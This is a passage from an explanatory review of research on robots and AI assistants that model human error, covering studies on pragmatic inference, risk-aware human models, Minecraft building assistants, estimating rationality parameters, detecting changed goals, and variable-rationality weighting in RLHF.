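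The participants also rated the pragmatic robot higher on every scale, including trust, capability and how smoothly the pair worked together. Ten of the 12 preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with.

Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One reported "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" whichever robot she had. If these reports are accurate, the pilot mostly tested both robots with people who were teaching, the case where the theorem favours the pragmatic robot.

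### Why the two studies differ

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. One found a small difference that could be due to chance, and the other found a marginal overall gain with 12 participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Their designs also differ in ways that could affect the results.

In the kitchen, a signal is one choice among four options, and a participant can work out from the recipes which ingredient reveals hers. The robot can do the same calculation. On the coloured grid, a signal is a whole route. People can show that orange is safe by stepping on it once, staying on it or circling, and a model based on one of these behaviours may misinterpret another. The pilot's tasks were therefore unusually easy to teach in, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the short rounds may have made teaching easier.

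The kitchen task was also interactive, so participants saw how the robot responded and could adjust in the next round. The teachers on the grid never saw what anyone learned from them, and they were addressing another person rather than a robot. People may teach robots differently, but the recordings can't show whether they do.

The effect of the instructions is harder to assess. Telling people that a robot expects to be taught should make more of them teach, which would help the pragmatic robot. It could also affect the ratings directly, since a "student" may sound like a better partner than an "observer". Neither study varied the description and the robot independently, which would be necessary to separate these effects.

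For a designer, the pragmatic robot is a better choice when signals are few and obvious and when people know how the robot will interpret them. The recordings from the grid show that a person who wants to teach must also do so in the way the robot's model assumes.

### People facing risk

The models in these two studies assume that, apart from noise, people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, but psychologists have long known that people often don't. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested whether a robot that accounts for this is a better partner.

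Their human model is cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed to describe choices between gambles. It changes both the rewards and the probabilities before combining them. A reward R counts as

v(R) = R^a if it is a gain, and −λ(−R)^b if it is a loss.

If a and b are below 1, the difference between 100 and 110 feels smaller than the difference between 0 and 10. If λ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains of the same size. For gains, a probability p counts as

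w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and losses have a similar formula. With γ below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. The model then applies the Boltzmann formula to these altered values, so the person still makes random errors as well.

In the first study, Kwon and colleagues surveyed 30 people, who each imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would bring a $500 ticket, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. The researchers varied the chance that the light would turn red (5% or 95%), how much the driver knew about that chance, and whether there was an eight-second time limit.

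Most people chose to stop in every version. Stopping was the right decision when the light turned red 95% of the time, but driving on had the higher expected reward when it turned red only 5% of the time. Carelessness alone does not explain this, because participants picked the better option 93% of the time in control questions where one option was far better.

The noisily rational model cannot predict that most people will choose the worse option. The closest it can get is an even split, when β is 0. The risk-aware model predicted the choices much better in the 5% case, by modeling the drivers as overestimating both the chance of a red light and the harm it would do. The two models did equally well in the 95% case.

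In a second study, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower together. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable tower took less effort and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. In an online survey of 50 people, most chose the stable tower.

The risk-aware model can explain this with the curve for gains alone. If a is 0.5, the stable tower is valued at √20, or 4.5, and the unstable one at 0.2 × √105, or 2.0. But the model does not always predict caution. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 (a = 0.88 and γ = 0.61), the 20% chance is weighted as 26%, and the unstable tower has the higher value, 15.7 against 14.0. A robot therefore has to estimate the parameters from people doing the task instead of using published values. Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with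 too little data could overfit. The survey is also a lenient test of the risk-aware model, because it measured how well each model reproduced the choices it was fitted to, which favours the one with more parameters.

The laboratory study is more informative because it measured how well the pairs worked together. Ten people each had ten practice rounds with the arm, then one round with a robot that used the noisily rational model and one with a robot that used the risk-aware model. The participants knew the goal was to score as many points as possible.

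Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted that they would build the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup that the person was about to take and then had to replan. With the risk-aware robot, people finished in less time and the arm travelled a shorter distance, and both differences were statistically significant. People also felt they had worked more efficiently with it. Their preference for it was only marginally significant (p < 0.07), and their other ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots.

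The study was small, with ten people and two scored rounds each, but it links a better human model to a better result for the pair. The robot already knew the points and probabilities and only had to predict what the person would do. Inferring rewards is harder. Suppose the robot doesn't know what an unstable tower is worth to a person if it stays up, and assumes that she maximizes expected points. When she keeps choosing the stable tower, the robot infers that the unstable one is worth less than 100 points to her if it stays up, although its true value is 105.

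The error is small here because the two options are worth 21 and 20 points. Kwon and colleagues found that modeling risk mattered most when the options were close in value, since people chose well when one was much better. The cautious choice was an error for these participants because they were trying to maximize points, but someone who dislikes watching towers fall would be right to build the stable one.

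### Learning a human model for a large task

All of these tasks have few actions and at most eight possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues' 2025 Minecraft building task has about 10^400 possible houses, so the assistant can't apply Bayes' rule to each one. Instead, its neural network estimates how likely each of ten block types is to belong at each position in the grid. The network learns this by playing with a simulated human, and the quality of the assistant depends on how realistic that human is.

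To find out what real builders do, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. The builder saw the goal as a transparent blueprint in the game. In half the sessions the builder worked alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint.

They then made eight human models of three kinds:

- Two were planners, which learned to build the house efficiently and used no recordings. One of them, trained with PPO and a bonus for randomness, approximates a Boltzmann-rational human.
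- Three were imitators, neural networks that learned to predict the recorded actions. One learned from the sessions alone, one from the sessions with a helper, and one from both.
- Three combined each imitator with planning, a method called piKL. It searches ahead for actions that earn reward but favours those the imitator considers likely.

The next table compares four of the models with real builders. Cross entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better. The cross-entropy figures are for people building alone. The other columns show how much of the house was complete after a given time.

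| Builder | Cross entropy | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planner (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| planner (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| imitator, all sessions | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

If the cross entropies are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the PPO planner gave people's actual actions a typical probability of about 1 in 200,000, compared with about 1 in 7 for the best imitation model. The planners also built about three times as fast as people in the first three minutes. The PPO planner was far too efficient to predict people well, but a noisier planner might have done better, so the table doesn't rule out every Boltzmann model.

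The imitator predicts single actions best, but its small errors add up over a session until it reaches situations that the recordings don't cover, and it builds much more slowly than people do. The piKL model predicts slightly less accurately but builds at nearly the human pace.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a separate assistant with each of the eight models, then paired every assistant with every simulated human to test what happens when the assistant's human model is wrong. The assistants trained with piKL humans did best overall, in how much of the house the pair finished and in how few actions the human needed. Those trained with the planners did worst. An imitator predicted human actions best, so again the most accurate predictions did not lead to the best assistant. The likely reason here is that the imitator works slowly, which teaches the assistant to expect a partner who gets stuck.

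### Comparing assistants, first with simulated builders

For the remaining tests, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all sessions. They compared it with two assistants built the way companies commonly build AI assistants.

The first assistant was a counterpart to autocomplete tools for programmers. Laidlaw and colleagues had the imitator build 10,000 houses and trained a network to predict the imitator's next action without seeing the blueprint. The assistant acts when the network predicts the human's next action with high confidence. To make the second assistant, they trained this network further to copy the experienced player who had helped in nine of the recorded sessions. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate answers written by people.

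The simulated human in this comparison was the same piKL model:

| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| fine-tuned on the expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human about 66 actions, while the other two saved four or five. The human and AssistanceZero together completed 2.6 ± 2.4 percentage points more of the house than the human did alone. Because that gain is so uncertain, the saved actions are the clearer benefit. AssistanceZero also had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained with exactly this simulated human.

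### The same assistants with real builders

In the human study, sixteen participants each built one house five times, from a blueprint picked at random from houses that were not used in training. The first attempt was practice. In the other four, participants worked once each alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order varied between participants, which matters because people get faster at a house they have built before. Participants did not know which assistant they had.

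Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

The way the assistant handled corrections particularly impressed participants. In one recorded example, it built the walls too high. The participant broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. It also learned to dig out a foundation after watching someone outline it. Nobody programmed these responses. Breaking a misplaced block improves the house and also gives the assistant information, so a person can correct the assistant without intending to teach it.

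This is the strongest evidence so far that an assistant trained on an approximate human model can help real people with a large task. It is weaker evidence about which human model to use, because participants worked with only one of the eight AssistanceZero assistants, and the comparison between human models was made only with simulated builders. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy and might have done better with more.

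The builders also had an unusually clear goal, which never changed and was shown in full on the screen. Someone designing a house while building it would place blocks that she later regrets, and an assistant trained on people who follow a blueprint could mistake those blocks for firm decisions.

### Adding words to actions

People who cook or build together usually talk as well, which gives a robot evidence of their goals that doesn't depend on how well they act. Someone who reaches for the nearer tool out of habit, for example, can still say which job she has in mind. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooking robot that uses both kinds of evidence. The person gives a vague preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", and starts to cook. A language model proposes dishes that fit both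 the words and the actions. The robot can also ask a question, but only when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting.

They tested it on 967 simulated meals in which the robot had no list of possible recipes:

| What the robot used | Right dish as top guess | Unnecessary steps per meal |
|---|---|---|
| actions only | 49.8% of the time | 11.8 |
| actions and stated preferences | 57.5% | 4.9 |
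| actions, preferences and questions | 75.2% | 4.1 |

The robot asked roughly two questions per meal. With a larger language model, the version that asked questions did even better. Its top guess was right 78.9% of the time, with 3.1 unnecessary steps.

In Ghose and colleagues' experiments, the simulated cooks never made a mistake, so every unnecessary step was the robot's. The tests with people covered three meals with members of the same research group. One person asked for something quick and began a smoothie, and the robot started blending before all the ingredients were there. Another was making a salad. The robot could not identify the dish from the vegetables, so it asked whether the food would go in a pan or a bowl. Once it had the answer, it helped with the salad, apart from one wrong step with the oil. Each decision took the robot 12 to 14 seconds. Ghose and colleagues leave cooks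 who choose badly, or who change their minds halfway, to future work.

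## Tests of robots that estimate how a person errs

A robot with the wrong model of human error can try to correct the model. The simplest way is to keep the Boltzmann formula but estimate β from the person's choices instead of fixing it in advance.

### Measuring β on a known goal

Choices alone reveal only the product of β and the reward, so the robot needs some choices for which it already knows the reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* obtains them in a calibration phase. The person receives a reward function r′ to pursue, and the robot records which option c_h she chooses. It then picks the β that makes her choice most probable:

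β̂ = the β that maximises β r′(c_h) − ln Σ exp(β r′(c))

The sum runs over all the options c that she had. With several choices, the robot adds up these expressions before maximising.

In the two-tool task, someone who picks the right tool for 15 of 20 known jobs has an estimated β of ln(15/5), or 1.10. If someone gets all 20 right, the estimate is infinite, because every increase in β makes a perfect record more probable. A person who is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, and the robot would then treat her next mistake as impossible. A designer can prevent this by capping β.

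The robot estimates a separate β for each kind of feedback, since some kinds are harder to give than others:

- In a demonstration, the person steers through the task herself, and each step is a choice.
- In a comparison, she picks the better of two routes.
- With a stop command, she sees the robot's planned route and chooses where it should end.

The main tests used simulated people on a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours. The robot had to infer what each colour was worth, with 1,000 candidate reward functions to consider. It calibrated β on five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions, then used five more pieces to infer a new reward function. The average error in β was about 0.05 for demonstrations and stop commands and 0.06 for comparisons. With noisily rational people, the robot did about as well as one that knew the true β.

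A robot that always assumed a β of 1 did much worse when the person was less reliable than that. When she was more reliable, the robot inferred her rewards less accurately but lost little by acting on them. One reason is that if she makes no mistakes, her true reward function is among the best explanations of her choices whatever β the robot assumes. A designer who can't measure β is therefore safer guessing low.

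Fitting β can also help when a person's errors are systematic. One simulated person was short-sighted and also paid too much attention to the highest reward on her route. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random, regret was 0.37 with a β of 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of both biases. (The last two figures are too uncertain to separate.)

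Measuring β on known goals did not help with people who were optimistic or pessimistic about chance events, because the β that fitted them best varied from one reward function to the next. When these biases were very strong, every candidate reward function explained the behaviour about equally badly. When people were extremely short-sighted, many reward functions explained the behaviour equally well, so the robot still could not identify the right one.

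The estimate also affects what the robot should ask for. A reliable person's demonstration is very informative because she has picked one route out of many. An unreliable person will often demonstrate a route that reveals little about her goal, so it can be better to ask her to compare two routes that the robot has chosen to make her answer informative.

Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons for five reward functions each, using controls designed to make demonstrating difficult. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations but not from the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. However, calibration assumes that people pursue an assigned goal the same way they pursue their own. Someone who takes more care over her own goals would have a higher β when pursuing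 them.

### Losing confidence when no goal fits

Calibration happens before the task, but a person may start to behave unexpectedly during it. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a drone that re-estimates β as it flies through a room where someone is walking. The drone assumes that the person is taking the shortest path to a known goal. It assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as the person moves.

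Here β measures how well the drone's model explains the person's behavior, whether or not she is making mistakes. She is acting sensibly if she walks around a puddle of coffee, but if the drone's model doesn't include the coffee, her path counts as an unnecessary detour.

Suppose she is 5 metres from the goal and can step 1 metre forwards, backwards, left or right. The drone considers only two values of β, 10 and 0.05. A forward step multiplies the odds in favour of 10 by 3.8. A step to the left multiplies the odds in favour of 0.05 by nearly 15,000, which is enough to outweigh seven expected steps.

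As β falls, the drone's predictions of her position spread over more of the room. The drone rejects any route with more than a 1% estimated chance of collision at any moment, so these wider predictions make it more cautious. It also gives less weight to older observations, which lets β rise again when she becomes predictable.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with three drones. One drone estimated β, another kept it at 10, and the third kept it at 0.05.

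- When the drones knew the person's goal and the floor was clear, all three performed about equally well.
- When she had to avoid coffee that the drones didn't know about, the one that estimated β generally kept further away from her and also arrived sooner.
- When she walked to a goal that was not on the drones' list, it kept no further away than the others but arrived several seconds sooner.

The method made the drone safer in only one of the three situations. The walkers were recorded and could not react to the drone, which matches the method's assumption that people ignore it. The drone loses confidence in its predictions only when a person's behaviour fits none of the goals it knows. If someone walks out of habit to a known goal that isn't the one they want, their behaviour looks entirely predictable, and the drone becomes more confident in its mistake.

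### Counting similar options together

Adjusting β does not fix the drawer problem, in which ten copies of the wrong tool reduce the predicted chance of picking the right one to 21% at β = 1. The model in *LESS is More* divides the weight of each option by the number of similar options around it. For a path ξ with reward R(ξ), the probability is

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here s(ξ, ξ′) measures how similar two paths are in features such as length or distance from an obstacle, and the sum runs over all available paths ξ′. The value of s falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. Ten identical tools now together have the weight of one, which raises the probability of the right tool to 73%.

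An online experiment in 2020 tested whether people choose this way. One group saw two equally short routes around an obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left one. A second group of 37 people saw the same routes plus two more that were similar to the right-hand one. The Boltzmann formula predicts that the share choosing left will fall to 23%, and the corrected model predicts no change, but 41% chose left. That share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected model's, although a test with 37 people could easily have missed a small effect.

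The correction also made inference more accurate in simulations and more robust when people taught a seven-jointed robot arm. However, the correction depends on the robot's features, so the robot will treat two routes as copies of the same option if it does not represent a difference between them that matters to the person.

### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann formula also treats every error as a fresh accident. A cook who has gone the long way round the counter five times is no more likely, according to the formula, to do it a sixth time. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, dealt with this by applying the formula to whole policies instead of single actions:

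P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of π)

The robot starts with this distribution over the policies π that a person might follow, then updates it as it watches her. Suppose a policy takes the long way round with probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and the exponent falls by 3 as q goes from 0 to 1. The robot initially gives the long way a probability of 28%. After seeing her take it five times in a row, the robot raises that to 80%.

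A realistic task has far too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan used neural networks to sample policies and to predict a person's next action from her earlier ones. They tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare meals together. The method predicted people's actions and supported cooperation about as well as models trained to imitate human players, and it needed far less human data.

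The method predicts the behaviour of a partner whose task is known. If the goal is unknown, a repeated detour could be a habit or a preference, and the robot can't tell which from the repetition alone.

### A faulty memory

Some apparent errors are sensible responses to a false belief. A person who looks for her phone in the wrong room may have forgotten where she left it. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) modelled such errors with simulated people in a T-shaped maze. The person can look at an object in a side room and must then walk to the arm of the maze that contains the same object. At every step, she loses each memory of the object with probability θ.

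When θ is 0.4, the memory of a single look has a 22% chance of lasting three steps. If a person looked three times and each memory had to last three steps, she would have a 52% chance of remembering the object. The simulated people plan around their forgetfulness. They look for longer at θ = 0.4, go back to check at θ = 0.7, and guess without looking at θ = 1. A robot that modeled only random error would treat the second trip to the side room as a mistake.

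The robot estimates θ by simulating many possible people, each with her own θ and surviving memories. It gives more weight to those who would have acted as the real person did. After 100 steps, its average error in θ was 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could remind the person of what she had seen or tell her where to go, which carried a higher penalty. The assistant rarely interrupted people with good memories. It gave more reminders and directions to those with moderate memory loss, and mostly directions to those who would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

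These results came from favourable conditions. The robot knew the maze, the person's task and the way her memory failed, and her true θ was always one of the 11 values it considered. It had to infer only the bias, whereas a robot that helps with an unknown goal has to infer the goal as well.

### Learning the bias from examples

Each of these models specifies in advance what kind of error to look for. A robot could instead learn from examples how a particular person turns her goals into actions.

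The example of the two tools shows what a robot might gain by learning how a person errs. Suppose the person picks tool A partly out of habit, 90% of the time when she wants job A and 60% of the time when she wants job B. In ten picks for job B, she will typically pick A six times and B four times. A robot that has fitted a single β to her overall accuracy of 65% becomes 78% sure that she wants job A. A robot that has learned both percentages becomes 96% sure that she wants job B, because she would very rarely pick B four times in ten if she wanted job A.

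To learn those percentages, the robot has to know which job she wanted in the examples. More generally, a robot cannot separate goals from errors using behaviour alone, so it needs further assumptions to learn a bias. In 2019, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues examined two sets of assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming*. Both included the assumption that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. In addition, the robot either knew her reward function in some of the tasks or assumed that she was close to optimal.

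They modelled the person's planning with a neural network that predicts her actions from a map and a reward function. If the robot knew the rewards for some tasks, it trained the network on those tasks and then searched for the rewards that best explained her behaviour in the others. If it knew none, it first trained the network to plan almost optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

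In simulations with biased demonstrators, learning the planner could improve inference compared with assuming the wrong bias, but the loss from the network's approximate planning outweighed this gain. This is probably because the robot compensates for the network's bad planning by changing the inferred reward. Shah and colleagues concluded that robots would need to compromise between learning from data and building in known human biases.

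Better networks could reduce the loss but would not remove the need for those assumptions. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues trained their human models for AssistanceZero on recordings of people whose goal was known.

### Steering the person towards a revealing choice

A robot may need a less detailed model of the person if it can make her next choice easier to interpret. Suppose two dishes share three preparation steps and differ in a fourth, and the cook picks each step at random. Her first move has a 25% chance of revealing the dish. The chance rises to 50% if the robot has done two of the shared steps, and to 100% if it has done all three.

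The planner that Ghose and colleagues described in 2026 looks up to four moves ahead and scores each possible future. A future scores higher if the robot's actions are useful for many of the dishes the cook might still be making, so that they do little harm if the robot's current guess is wrong. It also scores higher the more the cook's next action would differ between those dishes. When the goal could be either a salad or a stew, for example, the robot finishes gathering the shared ingredients and leaves the cook to put the kale into the bowl or the pan.

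Simulated tests of the planner used 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps. The cook and the robot took turns, and the next table shows how many unnecessary steps each pair took.

| How the robot chose its actions | Extra steps per meal |
|---|---|
| steered the cook, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| sought the most information about the goal | 7.02 |
| steered the cook, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
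| acted on its current belief without steering | 11.0 |

The robot that sought the most information did badly because it often took actions useless for the actual meal. The robot that ignored the history combined steps that no recipe requires together. In two demonstrations on a real robot arm, with a researcher as the cook, the full planner took one extra step in one demonstration and three in the other, while the alternatives took between seven and ten.

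The simulated cooks always followed a valid recipe and never changed their goal, and the robot knew all 30 recipes. The method could be less reliable with a person who makes mistakes, because it brings her to the point where one action gives the robot the most information about her goal. A mistake there would also mislead the robot the most.

### Asking about what the person neglected

If a robot can talk with the person, it can ask for the evidence it lacks. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider people who teach some aspects of a task well and neglect others. For example, a person showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may reliably keep it away from a laptop but ignore how close it comes to people.

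A single β cannot describe a person who is careful about one feature and careless about another, so Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. A β of zero means the feature had no influence on her choices. The robot keeps what it learned about the features she taught well, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It then asks her to choose between pairs of movements, picking the pairs from which it would learn the most about what it still doesn't know. It can also tell her which feature to concentrate on.

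In simulations, the corrected starting belief performed 13.0% better than standard questioning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred reward, and combining them helped more than expected from their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

The robot in that study received the correct list of neglected features, whereas in the simulations it had to identify them itself. There it sometimes discarded good information about a feature that the person had taught well. Explanations became less useful as the questions went on. Someone who thinks only about the distance to people reveals nothing about how to weigh that distance against the distance to the laptop. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another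 preferred to balance all of them.

### Noticing that the goal has changed

A robot that assumes a fixed goal interprets a change of mind as a series of errors. Suppose a person picks tool A ten times for job A, then switches to job B and picks tool B three times. With β = 1, the robot still assigns a 99.9% probability to job A. Allowing for a 5% chance of a switch before each pick would lower that probability to 32%, but it would also keep the robot from becoming more than about 97% confident in either job, however consistent the person is.

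Cooking is harder because some earlier actions remain relevant after the cook switches recipes. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) gave a robot an explicit test for a changed goal. The robot tracks up to three sets of past actions that could each belong to a single recipe, and adds the cook's newest action to every set. If no set still fits a recipe, the robot concludes that the cook has changed her mind. It then removes earlier actions, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until those left, including the newest, fit a recipe.

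In a demonstration with a real arm, a researcher switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when she put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, and it began to help with the parfait. A comparison robot, which updated its belief after each action much as in the tool example, did not identify the new goal until the final step.

The simulations covered all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. Some of the simulated cooks changed their goal once, and some of those also made mistakes in 10% of their steps. Whether or not these cooks made mistakes, the robot using the new method found their second goal sooner than the comparison robot and caused fewer unnecessary steps. When the cook never changed her goal, both robots stopped making wrong guesses around the middle of the meal.

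Mistakes were common in the test. The recipe pairs took 28.7 steps on average, about half of them by the cook, so a cook who errs in 10% of her steps has a 77% chance of making at least one mistake. Ghose and colleagues' robot has no separate category for slips. If an action doesn't fit the cook's earlier ones, the robot infers a new goal, and because it always keeps the newest action, it may discard correct earlier ones. The robot can detect the error from her next few actions, but it may already have helped with the wrong dish. The method also needs a list of recipes and doesn't allow the cook to wait or repeat an action, although waiting was an important signal in Malik and colleagues' kitchen.

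### Varying β when training language models

Companies often train language models on human comparisons. People see two answers and choose the one they think is better, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Reward-model training usually assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann formula with the same β for every comparison, even though they are far more likely to err on some questions than on others.

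In May 2026, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposed giving each comparison its own β. Another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the person's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. A comparison with a low β has little effect on the scores. The judge rates the answer the person preferred, so someone who avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps a high β.

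The main test used questions that each had a sound answer and a biased one. Three quarters of the simulated labels marked the biased answer as better. Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before training. This rose to 67.6% after training with a variable β and fell to about 1.7% after training with a fixed β.

No fixed β could have solved this problem, because it multiplies every score difference by the same number and leaves the majority in charge. For the reward model to favour the sound answer, the labels that support it need a β at least three times as high as the biased labels. With five biased labels for every sound one, they need a β at least five times as high. Performance fell as the share of biased labels grew:

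| Biased labels per sound label | Sound answers, fixed β | Sound answers, variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. For the 21 types that it recognised more than 85% of the time, training with a variable β increased the share of sound answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. A small set of labelled examples for each type also helped by showing where the judge's ratings needed to be reversed.

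Real annotators may be harder to judge than simulated ones, whose biased answers came from questions designed to provoke known errors. Many of the comparisons used to train language models concern tone, length or taste, which have no correct answer to check against. A judge that lowers β in those cases may be correcting a bias or overruling a preference, and the paper warns of the risk of paternalism.
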